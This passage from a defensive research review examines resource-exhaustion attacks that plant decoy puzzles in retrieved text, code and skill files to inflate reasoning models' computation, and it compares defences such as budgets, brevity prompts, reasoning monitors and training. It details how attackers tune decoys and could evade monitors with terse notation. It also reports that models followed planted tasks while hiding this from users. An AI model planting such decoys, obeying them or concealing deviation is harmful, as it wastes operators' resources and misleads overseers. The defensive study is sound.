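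For each type of question, the operator could use its own records to set the budget at the reasoning length that 95% of past queries stayed under. About one legitimate query in 20 would hit that limit, so the system would need a gentler response than cutting the reasoning off, such as asking the user whether to continue. The records would also have to be free of attacks, because a decoy on a popular page could gradually raise the budget meant to contain it.

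### Asking the model to be brief

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the operator's prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested three such prompts in *CODE*, where the planted passages contain conflicting claims about the number the user wants. One prompt asked the model to be concise, another limited each reasoning step to a five-word draft, and the third stated a token budget. The table gives the token multiple under attack on HotpotQA, with accuracy in brackets.

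| Model | No defence | "Be concise" | Five-word steps | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8 (75%) | 8.6 (70%) | 8.5 (74%) | 14.6 (72%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9 (72%) | 4.5 (81%) | 4.4 (81%) | 5.6 (81%) |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7 (78%) | 3.3 (81%) | 2.9 (79%) | 3.5 (84%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 (62%) | 5.4 (64%) | 5.4 (56%) | 7.8 (52%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.6 (81%) | 3.4 (79%) | 3.9 (74%) | 2.1 (75%) |

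The prompts are only a few words long, yet on Qwen-Plus each one removed about nine-tenths of the extra reasoning. On Qwen-Plus, Gemini and GPT-5.1, the best prompt for each model beat the retrieval filter from the same experiments, but the filter did better on both DeepSeek models. Accuracy with the prompts was at least as high as with the filter in 14 of the 15 combinations.

The prompt that stated a budget was the least effective on four models and the most effective on GPT-5.1, so an operator would have to test the wording on the model in use. A model with a lower multiple can also use more reasoning tokens. Qwen-Plus, with a multiple of 2.9, used about 6,600, while DeepSeek-R1, with 8.5, used about 3,200, because R1 reasons much less about the clean questions.

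The accuracy figures do not show whether brevity harms ordinary queries, because the planted passages probably contained the right answer and Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy for prompts with nothing planted. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cites a test in which asking for concise reasoning shortened responses by about 48%, with negligible loss of accuracy outside mathematics. That result is more encouraging for applications that look up facts than for those that check calculations.

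I expect these prompts to be less effective against a Sudoku or a Markov decision process. A model can stop comparing conflicting claims at any point, but once it starts solving a puzzle it still has to work through the steps, even if it writes each one more briefly. A decoy also comes with its own instruction, which competes with the operator's, while the *CODE* passages contain no separate task.

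### Stopping once the answer is settled

Early stopping ends the reasoning when more of it seems unlikely to help. One method, Conformal Thinking, stops when the model is confident enough or when a question looks unlikely to benefit from more computation. It uses a statistical criterion to control the risk of stopping too soon. Such a criterion has to be calibrated on example queries. Its guarantee weakens if the real queries are different, and poisoned queries are deliberately different from ordinary ones.

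To cut a decoy short, the system can pause the reasoning every few hundred tokens, ask the model to answer the user's question, and stop once several answers in a row agree. On the Mars question, the model would probably answer each time that nobody has landed there, so the system could abandon the decoy early. If the system instead measured confidence in whatever the model was currently working out, it would wait for the model to solve the decoy.

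That check could fail on questions where the model's answer changes late in its reasoning. In the story of the missing letter, a model might name Bruno several times before it connects the borrowed ladder with Anna's height. A rule that stops the reasoning when repeated answers agree would then return the wrong answer. The rule would need testing on MuSR, with and without decoys.

Most work on early stopping aims to reduce computation on honest queries. Zhang and colleagues make this point in their survey of resource-consumption threats, where they find that few methods for shortening reasoning were designed as defences against attackers. Average savings on ordinary questions are a poor guide to the worst case an attacker can produce.

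### Reading the reasoning as it appears

A decoy that looks harmless in the input becomes easy to notice once the model starts solving it. Kumar and colleagues suggest using a smaller model or a set of simple rules to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, but they did not build such a monitor.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a reasoning monitor and tested it against OverThink and the deadlock attack, which keeps a model from concluding. The monitor is an ordinary language model that reads each step of the reasoning as it arrives and stops the process at the first unsafe one. Its prompt describes six kinds of fault, including calculation errors, loops and drifting away from the user's goal, and has rules to prevent false alarms when the reasoning model is only exploring an idea.

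On a fixed set of reasoning chains, the monitor identified where problems began with 92% accuracy, more than 17 percentage points better than existing checkers. In tests meant to resemble deployment, it let about 98% of valid reasoning continue and limited redundant tokens under denial-of-service attacks to 0.29 times or less. If that figure is relative to the normal length, the model used less than about 1.3 times its normal number of tokens. That is a smaller increase than any brevity prompt achieved in *CODE*, though the attacks and models were different.

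Checking whether the reasoning still serves the user's question is a much better test for a decoy than checking whether the reasoning is productive. The ReasoningBomb output judge was instructed to pass any productive reasoning.

A monitor also avoids some of the false alarms that input detectors raise, because it flags textbook exercises or a newspaper Sudoku only if the model starts solving them. If the user asks for help with problem 4, the monitor can check that the model is working on that problem and not on the decoy added as problem 5.

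Context-aware decoys remain harder, because each step of the planted calculation can appear to serve the user's question.

If one query in 10,000 is exposed to a decoy, a monitor that interrupts 2% of normal queries would stop about 200 of them for each attacked query. These interruptions need not do much harm, because rerunning every interrupted query would add at most about 2% to the reasoning done for normal traffic. The harm falls on users whose second run leaves out a page they needed.

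The monitor could cost more than that. Suppose a model reasons in 20 steps of 50 tokens, and the monitor rereads everything so far at each step. It would read 10,500 tokens to check 1,000. At GPT-5's prices, the reading would cost 1.3 cents and the reasoning 1 cent, so the monitor would more than double the reasoning cost of every benign query. A cheaper model, fewer checks or discounted rates for text it has already read would reduce the monitor's cost considerably.

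Companies that rent a closed model depend on its provider for this kind of monitoring. Kumar and colleagues also warn that models can write more cryptic reasoning when a prompt pressures them. An attacker might exploit this by asking the model to solve the puzzle in a terse private notation, but the effect on OverThink is untested.

### Loops and stalled progress

Other monitors detect reasoning that has stopped making progress. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, sort a model's output into direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Their tool, RADAR, identifies these states from the model's attention instead of its text.

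One of its measurements is the share of attention that the model gives to the prompt, as opposed to the text it has already generated. If the prompt has *p* tokens and *a*ⱼ(*l*) is the current token's attention to token *j* in layer *l*, that share is

average over *l* of Σ *a*ⱼ(*l*), for *j* from 1 to *p*

RADAR also compares which words receive attention in the prompt and in the generated text. A small classifier combines the trend in the first measurement, the level of the second and the length of the output so far. It scored an average F1 of 89.8% across five models. Some of that score may come from length alone, because loops run long.

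When RADAR detects excessive reflection or looping, it adjusts the model's attention towards the pattern seen in normal reasoning. This lowered the rate of looping by an average of 9.8 percentage points and largely preserved performance on ordinary requests. The warning signs appeared before the repetition, so acting on them wastes fewer tokens than waiting for repeated sentences.

A decoy may not produce those signs. A model solving a planted Markov decision process keeps going back to the prompt because the puzzle's numbers are there, and it makes real progress until it finishes. RADAR could reasonably classify this as useful reflection. Tools that look for repeated text or repeated internal activity, several of which Zhang and colleagues list in their survey, have the same problem. They suit attacks that trap a model in a cycle, and the survey finds few defences built specifically for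 reasoning that never ends.

An attack can make a model go over the same ground without repeating the same words. The attack in *Inducing Overthink* lengthens reasoning by disturbing the logic of a problem, and the longest responses it produced were full of self-contradiction and re-evaluation rather than copied sentences. The paper calls for monitors that detect reasoning loops but tests none. A detector sensitive enough to catch such responses might also flag a legitimate calculation that applies one formula twenty times with different numbers.

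### Slow attacks on agents

The problem is harder for agents because they work through many steps and honest tasks vary widely in length. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that shop online, handle email and operate a computer. The attack leads the agent to a page containing a demanding problem and text that encourages lengthy reasoning. These agents reread their history before each action, so the text keeps affecting them after they have left the page.

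The table covers runs in which the agent had opened the page. The email agents fell between the other two in reasoning and delay.

| Model | Agent | Time per task, normal → attacked | Reasoning multiple | Task accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Shopping | 18 s → 170 s | 5.1 | 92% → 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Computer | 20 s → 200 s | 5.7 | 91% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Shopping | 30 s → 325 s | 9.7 | 95% → 96% |
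| Llama 3.1 70B | Computer | 38 s → 360 s | 10.8 | 95% → 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Shopping | 28 s → 310 s | 9.1 | 96% → 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Computer | 34 s → 345 s | 10.0 | 96% → 96% |

Getting the agent to the page was less reliable. Without access to the model's internals, the attack succeeded in 39% to 58% of attempts, depending on the agent, the model and where the attacker placed the text. Two of the three models in the table are much older than those current agents use. The multiples count the visible thoughts and actions an agent writes, not hidden reasoning.

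Li and colleagues argue that limits on reasoning cannot fully solve this problem. Their attack keeps the agent on its task and produces the right result, so it does not trigger safeguards that look for wrong actions or forbidden content. A strict limit on tokens, time or tool calls will cut off legitimate long tasks, while a loose one lets the attacker use everything up to the limit. An attacker who knows the limit for a single step can add a little work to each step and spread it over more steps. Li and colleagues argue that monitors can miss the attack too, because a gradual increase in usage can stay within the normal variation of difficult tasks.

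The argument is sound, but limits can still be useful. Li and colleagues did not measure any defence, and the attacks in the table were not slow. For the shopping agent on Llama, a time limit of 90 seconds, three times the normal average, would have stopped a typical attacked run less than a third of the way through. An attacker who stayed under that limit could at most triple the average time, whereas the unrestricted attack multiplied it by almost eleven. The operator would still have to find out how many legitimate shopping tasks take longer than 90 seconds.

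Setting the budget for the whole task would also prevent an attacker from getting around a per-step limit by adding steps. The budget has to cover tool use as well as tokens. When Kumar and colleagues planted Markov decision processes in code repositories, the coding agents sometimes wrote a script to solve them, and a cap on reasoning tokens does not limit the part of the work done by the script. If an agent exceeds its budget, pausing to ask the user is safer than stopping outright, because a task abandoned halfway can leave an order unpaid or a file half edited.

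## Can a model be made to ignore decoys on its own?

If a model could recognise decoys as irrelevant and ignore them, an operator could give it the whole retrieved page without a filter or cap. Models might gain this ability as they become more capable, or developers might have to train them for it.

### Do strong models already dismiss decoys?

The clearest evidence that models can ignore decoys on their own comes from a paper on a rival attack. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to lengthen a model's reasoning by writing parts of the question in a numerical code, which the model must decode before it can answer. For comparison, the paper also tests OverThink's context-agnostic decoy on programming problems, where it had little effect on OpenAI's o3. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, o3's average response grew from 769 tokens to 951, and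 its accuracy stayed at about 97%. In one example in the paper, the model's output describes the decoy, a Markov decision process, as seemingly unrelated to the function it has to write, and the model ignores it.

Other models in the same test did much worse. The smaller o3-mini went from 839 tokens to 9,200 on HumanEval and still got 96% of the tasks right, which is the outcome an OverThink attacker wants. Two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, often failed the task. On BigCodeBench, a harder set, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 63% to 15% and Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 22%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fixed decoys fail as an attack because capable models dismiss them and weaker models make mistakes that users will notice.

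Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-5, which is newer than o3, used 5 to 20 times its normal reasoning under the same kind of attack. They did not test o3, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, and their tests differ. Judging by the printed example, the retrieved context in the programming test contained only the decoy, so o3 could ignore all of it and still write the function. GPT-5 received the decoy together with an article or story that it had to read to answer the question.

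The wording of the decoy also matters. Kumar and colleagues compared the reasoning that three versions produced on MuSR. The model treated the first as suspicious. The second set such a complicated problem that the model skipped the full solution as too long and assumed the result, which kept its reasoning short. The model solved the third in full. An attacker who can try several versions will keep the third. Zhu and colleagues, however, used a fixed template, and they had an interest in showing that the older attack was weak. Their result is good evidence that a strong model can dismiss a decoy that fits its surroundings badly, but not that it would dismiss a well-written one.

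### Newer models under the same attack

Kumar and colleagues argue that models are becoming more vulnerable with each generation. Under attack on FreshQA, reasoning rose from 1,710 tokens with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3,900 with Claude Fable 5, and from 2,180 with OpenAI's o3-mini to about 3,600 with GPT-5. Differences in price widen the gap. At the output prices the paper gives, the reasoning on an attacked query costs about 1 cent on o3-mini, 3.6 cents on GPT-5 and 20 cents on Fable 5.

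The trend depends on the models and questions compared. This table shows how many reasoning tokens four OpenAI models used under the context-agnostic attack, with the oldest model on the left.

| Question set | o1 | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 7,150 | 2,180 | 3,680 | 3,610 |
| SQuAD | 7,440 | 4,900 | 3,310 | 2,940 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 7,710 | 4,920 | 3,710 | 5,770 |
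| MuSR, object placement | 7,320 | 4,370 | 3,530 | 4,280 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 7,540 | 4,430 | 3,720 | 6,180 |

Starting the comparison with o1 instead of o3-mini shows a fall on every question set. GPT-5 is both newer and larger than o3-mini, so comparing them can't separate the effects of age and size. Between the two small models, o3-mini and o4-mini, reasoning under attack rose on FreshQA and fell on the other four sets. The Claude comparison has the same weakness, because Sonnet was a mid-range model and Fable 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable. Kumar and colleagues also give no figure for Fable 5's reasoning without an attack, so its token multiple is unknown.

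These results don't support a steady trend in either direction. Ordinary progress had not solved the problem by mid-2026, since Fable 5 still used thousands of tokens on a decoy whose basic design was more than a year old.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are a more realistic test, because they read files that strangers wrote. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in 30 examples each of README files, program code and skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular type of task. All three agents they tested still passed every unit test.

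| Agent and model | Type of token | No attack | README | Code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning | 225 | 319 (1.4×) | 253 (1.1×) | 622 (2.8×) |
| | Output | 2,495 | 6,464 | 5,314 | 10,545 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Reasoning | 186 | 729 (3.9×) | 752 (4.0×) | 795 (4.3×) |
| | Output | 2,657 | 8,955 | 7,471 | 9,929 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | Reasoning | 722 | 8,716 (12.1×) | 7,269 (10.1×) | 9,175 (12.7×) |
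| | Output | 182 | 403 | 1,398 | 389 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three on average. Its reasoning increased least, but its output at least doubled in every condition, because agents also write extra files to solve the decoy. With a poisoned skill file, Claude Code produced about 8,000 extra output tokens, while OpenCode produced about 8,500 extra reasoning tokens. The attack therefore added a similar number of tokens to both, and counting only reasoning tokens misses most of Claude Code's increase. Claude Code still does better when the decoy is in a README or in code.

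Each agent ran a different model, so the experiment can't separate the model's resistance from the agent software's. Running one model in all three agents would have helped separate them.

### How a planted task can ruin an answer

Most research on training models to ignore planted tasks concerns accuracy rather than extra computation. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning distraction, in which an attacker adds an unrelated task to the user's prompt, along with an instruction that makes the answer wrong, such as always choosing option E. The added tasks are competition mathematics, programming problems, logic puzzles, bracket matching and simple arithmetic.

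Before any special training, models differed widely in how well they ignored distractors. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 99% without a distractor and between 85% and 90% with one. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89% to below 1% with every type of distractor. Claude's advantage was smaller on mathematics, where logic puzzles used as distractors cut its accuracy from 98% to 69%.

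Zhang and colleagues found that simple arithmetic could do as much damage as competition problems, and they suggest that the extra reasoning itself destabilises the model. But when they gave DeepSeek-R1 an injected command without a puzzle, its accuracy on MMLU-Redux still fell below 1%, and it wrote fewer tokens than normal. The model seems to have failed mainly because it obeyed the command.

A distracted model often followed the planted task without telling the user. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, the model followed the task in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer, compared with 30% of Claude's.

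Training for better reasoning might make distraction worse, but the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one of which had extra training on problems with checkable answers. They write that this version was easier to distract, but the column headings in their table indicate the opposite. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) offers some support from a different setting, finding that models tuned for reasoning generally mention irrelevant visual cues more often than the models they were built from.

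### Training a model on planted tasks

To build training examples, Zhang and colleagues took ordinary prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection, and inserted a random type of distractor at a random position in each. Three open reasoning models answered each prompt three times. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 4 for correctness and marked whether the distractor had influenced it. The researchers dropped prompts that every model handled well, because a model would learn little from them.

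They then trained in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses. If *x* is a prompt with a distractor and *y*⁺ is a correct, undistracted response, training reduces

−log π(*y*⁺ | *x*)

where π is the probability the model gives to that response. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,100 examples. They chose responses in which a high share of sentences moved towards the answer and had a clear link to the question.

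The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs. Each pair adds a bad response *y*⁻ to the same prompt, and training reduces

−log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] )

π₀ is the model as it was before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the good response relative to the bad one. There were 1,500 pairs, and human and model annotators kept a pair only if the good response was more faithful, correct, complete and concise.

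The table shows results on MMLU-Redux for the four models that Zhang and colleagues trained, before and after both stages of training. The attacked figures are averages over mathematics, programming and logic distractors. The attacked token counts before training may cover a different mix of positions in the prompt, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked |
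|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63% → 65% | 30% → 39% | 1,585 → 2,772 | 6,560 → 3,110 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80% → 80% | 14% → 61% | 1,095 → 1,793 | 3,540 → 1,920 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 82% | 4% → 58% | 1,790 → 1,784 | 2,900 → 2,180 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 75% → 76% | 7% → 55% | 2,183 → 10,819 | 6,320 → 12,140 |

Qwen3-8B gained 53 points here and 52 on JudgeLM, a test of judging which of two answers is better. Nearly all the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training alone changed little, and adding it after fine-tuning gained at most about five points. DeepSeek-Llama-8B benefited much less. The paper reports a 40-point gain for it on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but the reported score of 56.6% is the sum of its three scores, not their average. The average is about 19%, a gain of roughly two points.

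Clean accuracy held up well. Across four models and five benchmarks, it never changed by more than four points in either direction.

The increase in tokens used on clean questions is a much bigger concern. After training, Phi used about five times as many tokens on MMLU-Redux, more than the untrained model used under attack. DeepSeek-Llama-8B went from 417 tokens to 3,889 on JudgeLM. Only the Qwen models stayed near their old levels on most benchmarks, and even they wrote considerably more on IFEval. The models may have picked up a wordier style from the larger models whose responses they imitated. An operator who used the trained Phi model to save money would spend more on ordinary queries.

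### Would this training stop an OverThink decoy?

The training might not transfer to OverThink decoys. Zhang and colleagues chose distractors that conflict with the user's task, so the model cannot do both, and their training teaches it to choose the user's task. An OverThink decoy creates no such conflict, because the model can solve it and still do what the user asked.

The preference pairs have a related gap because, according to the paper's appendix, a bad response had to score 0 for correctness. A response that spent 7,000 tokens on a decoy and then gave the right answer would score 4, so it could never be a bad example. Supervised fine-tuning is more promising because its examples had to be undistracted as well as correct.

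Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show that resistance to one set of decoys does not necessarily transfer to another. Zhang and colleagues' distractors lengthened its responses on MMLU-Redux by at most 23%, but under OverThink it used 5 times its normal amount of reasoning on FreshQA and 20 times on SQuAD.

It is also unclear whether the trained models would ignore a new kind of distractor. The training data covered the same types of distractor as the tests, and Zhang and colleagues report no result for a type they left out of training. The competition mathematics distractors came from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so some of the test distractors may also have appeared in the training data. The distractors open with very similar wording, and a model could learn to spot that wording without learning to judge relevance.

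### Rewarding the model for finding the useful text

Another approach is to train the model to pick out helpful text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested models on eleven benchmarks after adding irrelevant documents, irrelevant chat histories or "hard negatives", texts that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. Seven models lost between 8% and 81% of their average score, depending on the model and the type of noise.

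Lee and colleagues then trained three open models on a separate noisy collection. Some training runs used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. They added a rationale-aware reward (RARE) to the ordinary outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The model earns RARE if it copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked section of its reasoning and a judge finds that this section matches the reference text.

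The table gives average scores across the eleven benchmarks with hard negatives present.

| Model | No training | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE gave the best average for every model and type of noise, though its advantage over the outcome reward was usually small. The largest gain in the paper, from 35.7 to 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, looks like an arithmetic error. The paper averages scores using the harmonic mean, which gives about 45 for the eleven scores behind this result.

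Supervised fine-tuning did badly in Lee and colleagues' experiments, although it produced nearly all the gains in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older skills. The studies also used different training material. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on full, heavily filtered reasoning traces, while Lee and colleagues trained their models to produce an answer and the supporting reference. The tests may matter just as much, because Lee and colleagues drew their training and test noise from different sources. Fine-tuning could look much better when the distractors in the test resemble those in training.

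Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether RARE would reduce the number of tokens a model wastes on a decoy. An outcome reward gives a model no incentive to avoid this waste, since a model that solves a decoy Sudoku and then answers correctly earns the full reward. RARE has a weaker form of the same problem, because the model could copy out the right sentence from the article, earn the extra reward and still solve the Sudoku. A developer would probably also need to penalise wasted tokens, without discouraging the long reasoning that hard questions need.

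In the same study, distractors that resembled the question more closely produced longer reasoning and lower accuracy, while longer distractors did not lengthen the output. This fits the larger effect of context-aware decoys on GPT-5, and it suggests that training only on obviously unrelated puzzles would leave out the decoys that lengthen reasoning more.

### Ignoring a problem that the user wants solved

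Training can also teach a model to ignore too much. A model that has learned to skip every exercise in retrieved text won't help a student who asks about one, which is the same kind of error as a detector blocking a harmless course page.

The closest test is by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They examined two defences against ordinary prompt injection, StruQ (supervised fine-tuning) and SecAlign (preference training). They put two harmless, unrelated questions in one prompt and checked whether the model answered both.

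Without a defence, Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With StruQ, it refused 90% of them, and its accuracy on them fell from 62% to 5%. Refusals of the first questions rose only from 0.5% to 6%. SecAlign raised Llama's refusals of the second questions less, to 34%, but it raised those of another model, Mistral, from 2% to 90%.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which attacks often come late in the prompt. The models apparently learned to distrust the end of a prompt instead of judging the instructions there. Zhang and colleagues varied the position of their distractors, which should prevent that shortcut. Their models could still learn to distrust any request to solve a problem before doing something else, including requests from users. The clean benchmarks in their paper were not designed to test for this.

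Llama with StruQ also wrote shorter responses to harmless questions, which Li and colleagues interpret as lost reasoning. A decoy defence with the same side effect would appear to save tokens while making the model worse at hard questions. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) cites further evidence that defensive fine-tuning can weaken a model's general abilities without protecting it much against attackers who adapt.

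Coding agents make the balance especially difficult. Skill files exist to give an agent instructions, so it can't ignore them all, but they were also the most effective place for a decoy in all three agents. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request. Developers could teach this with pairs of examples that contain the same page and puzzle, where the user wants the puzzle solved in one example and asks about something else in the other. None of these training studies reports using such pairs.
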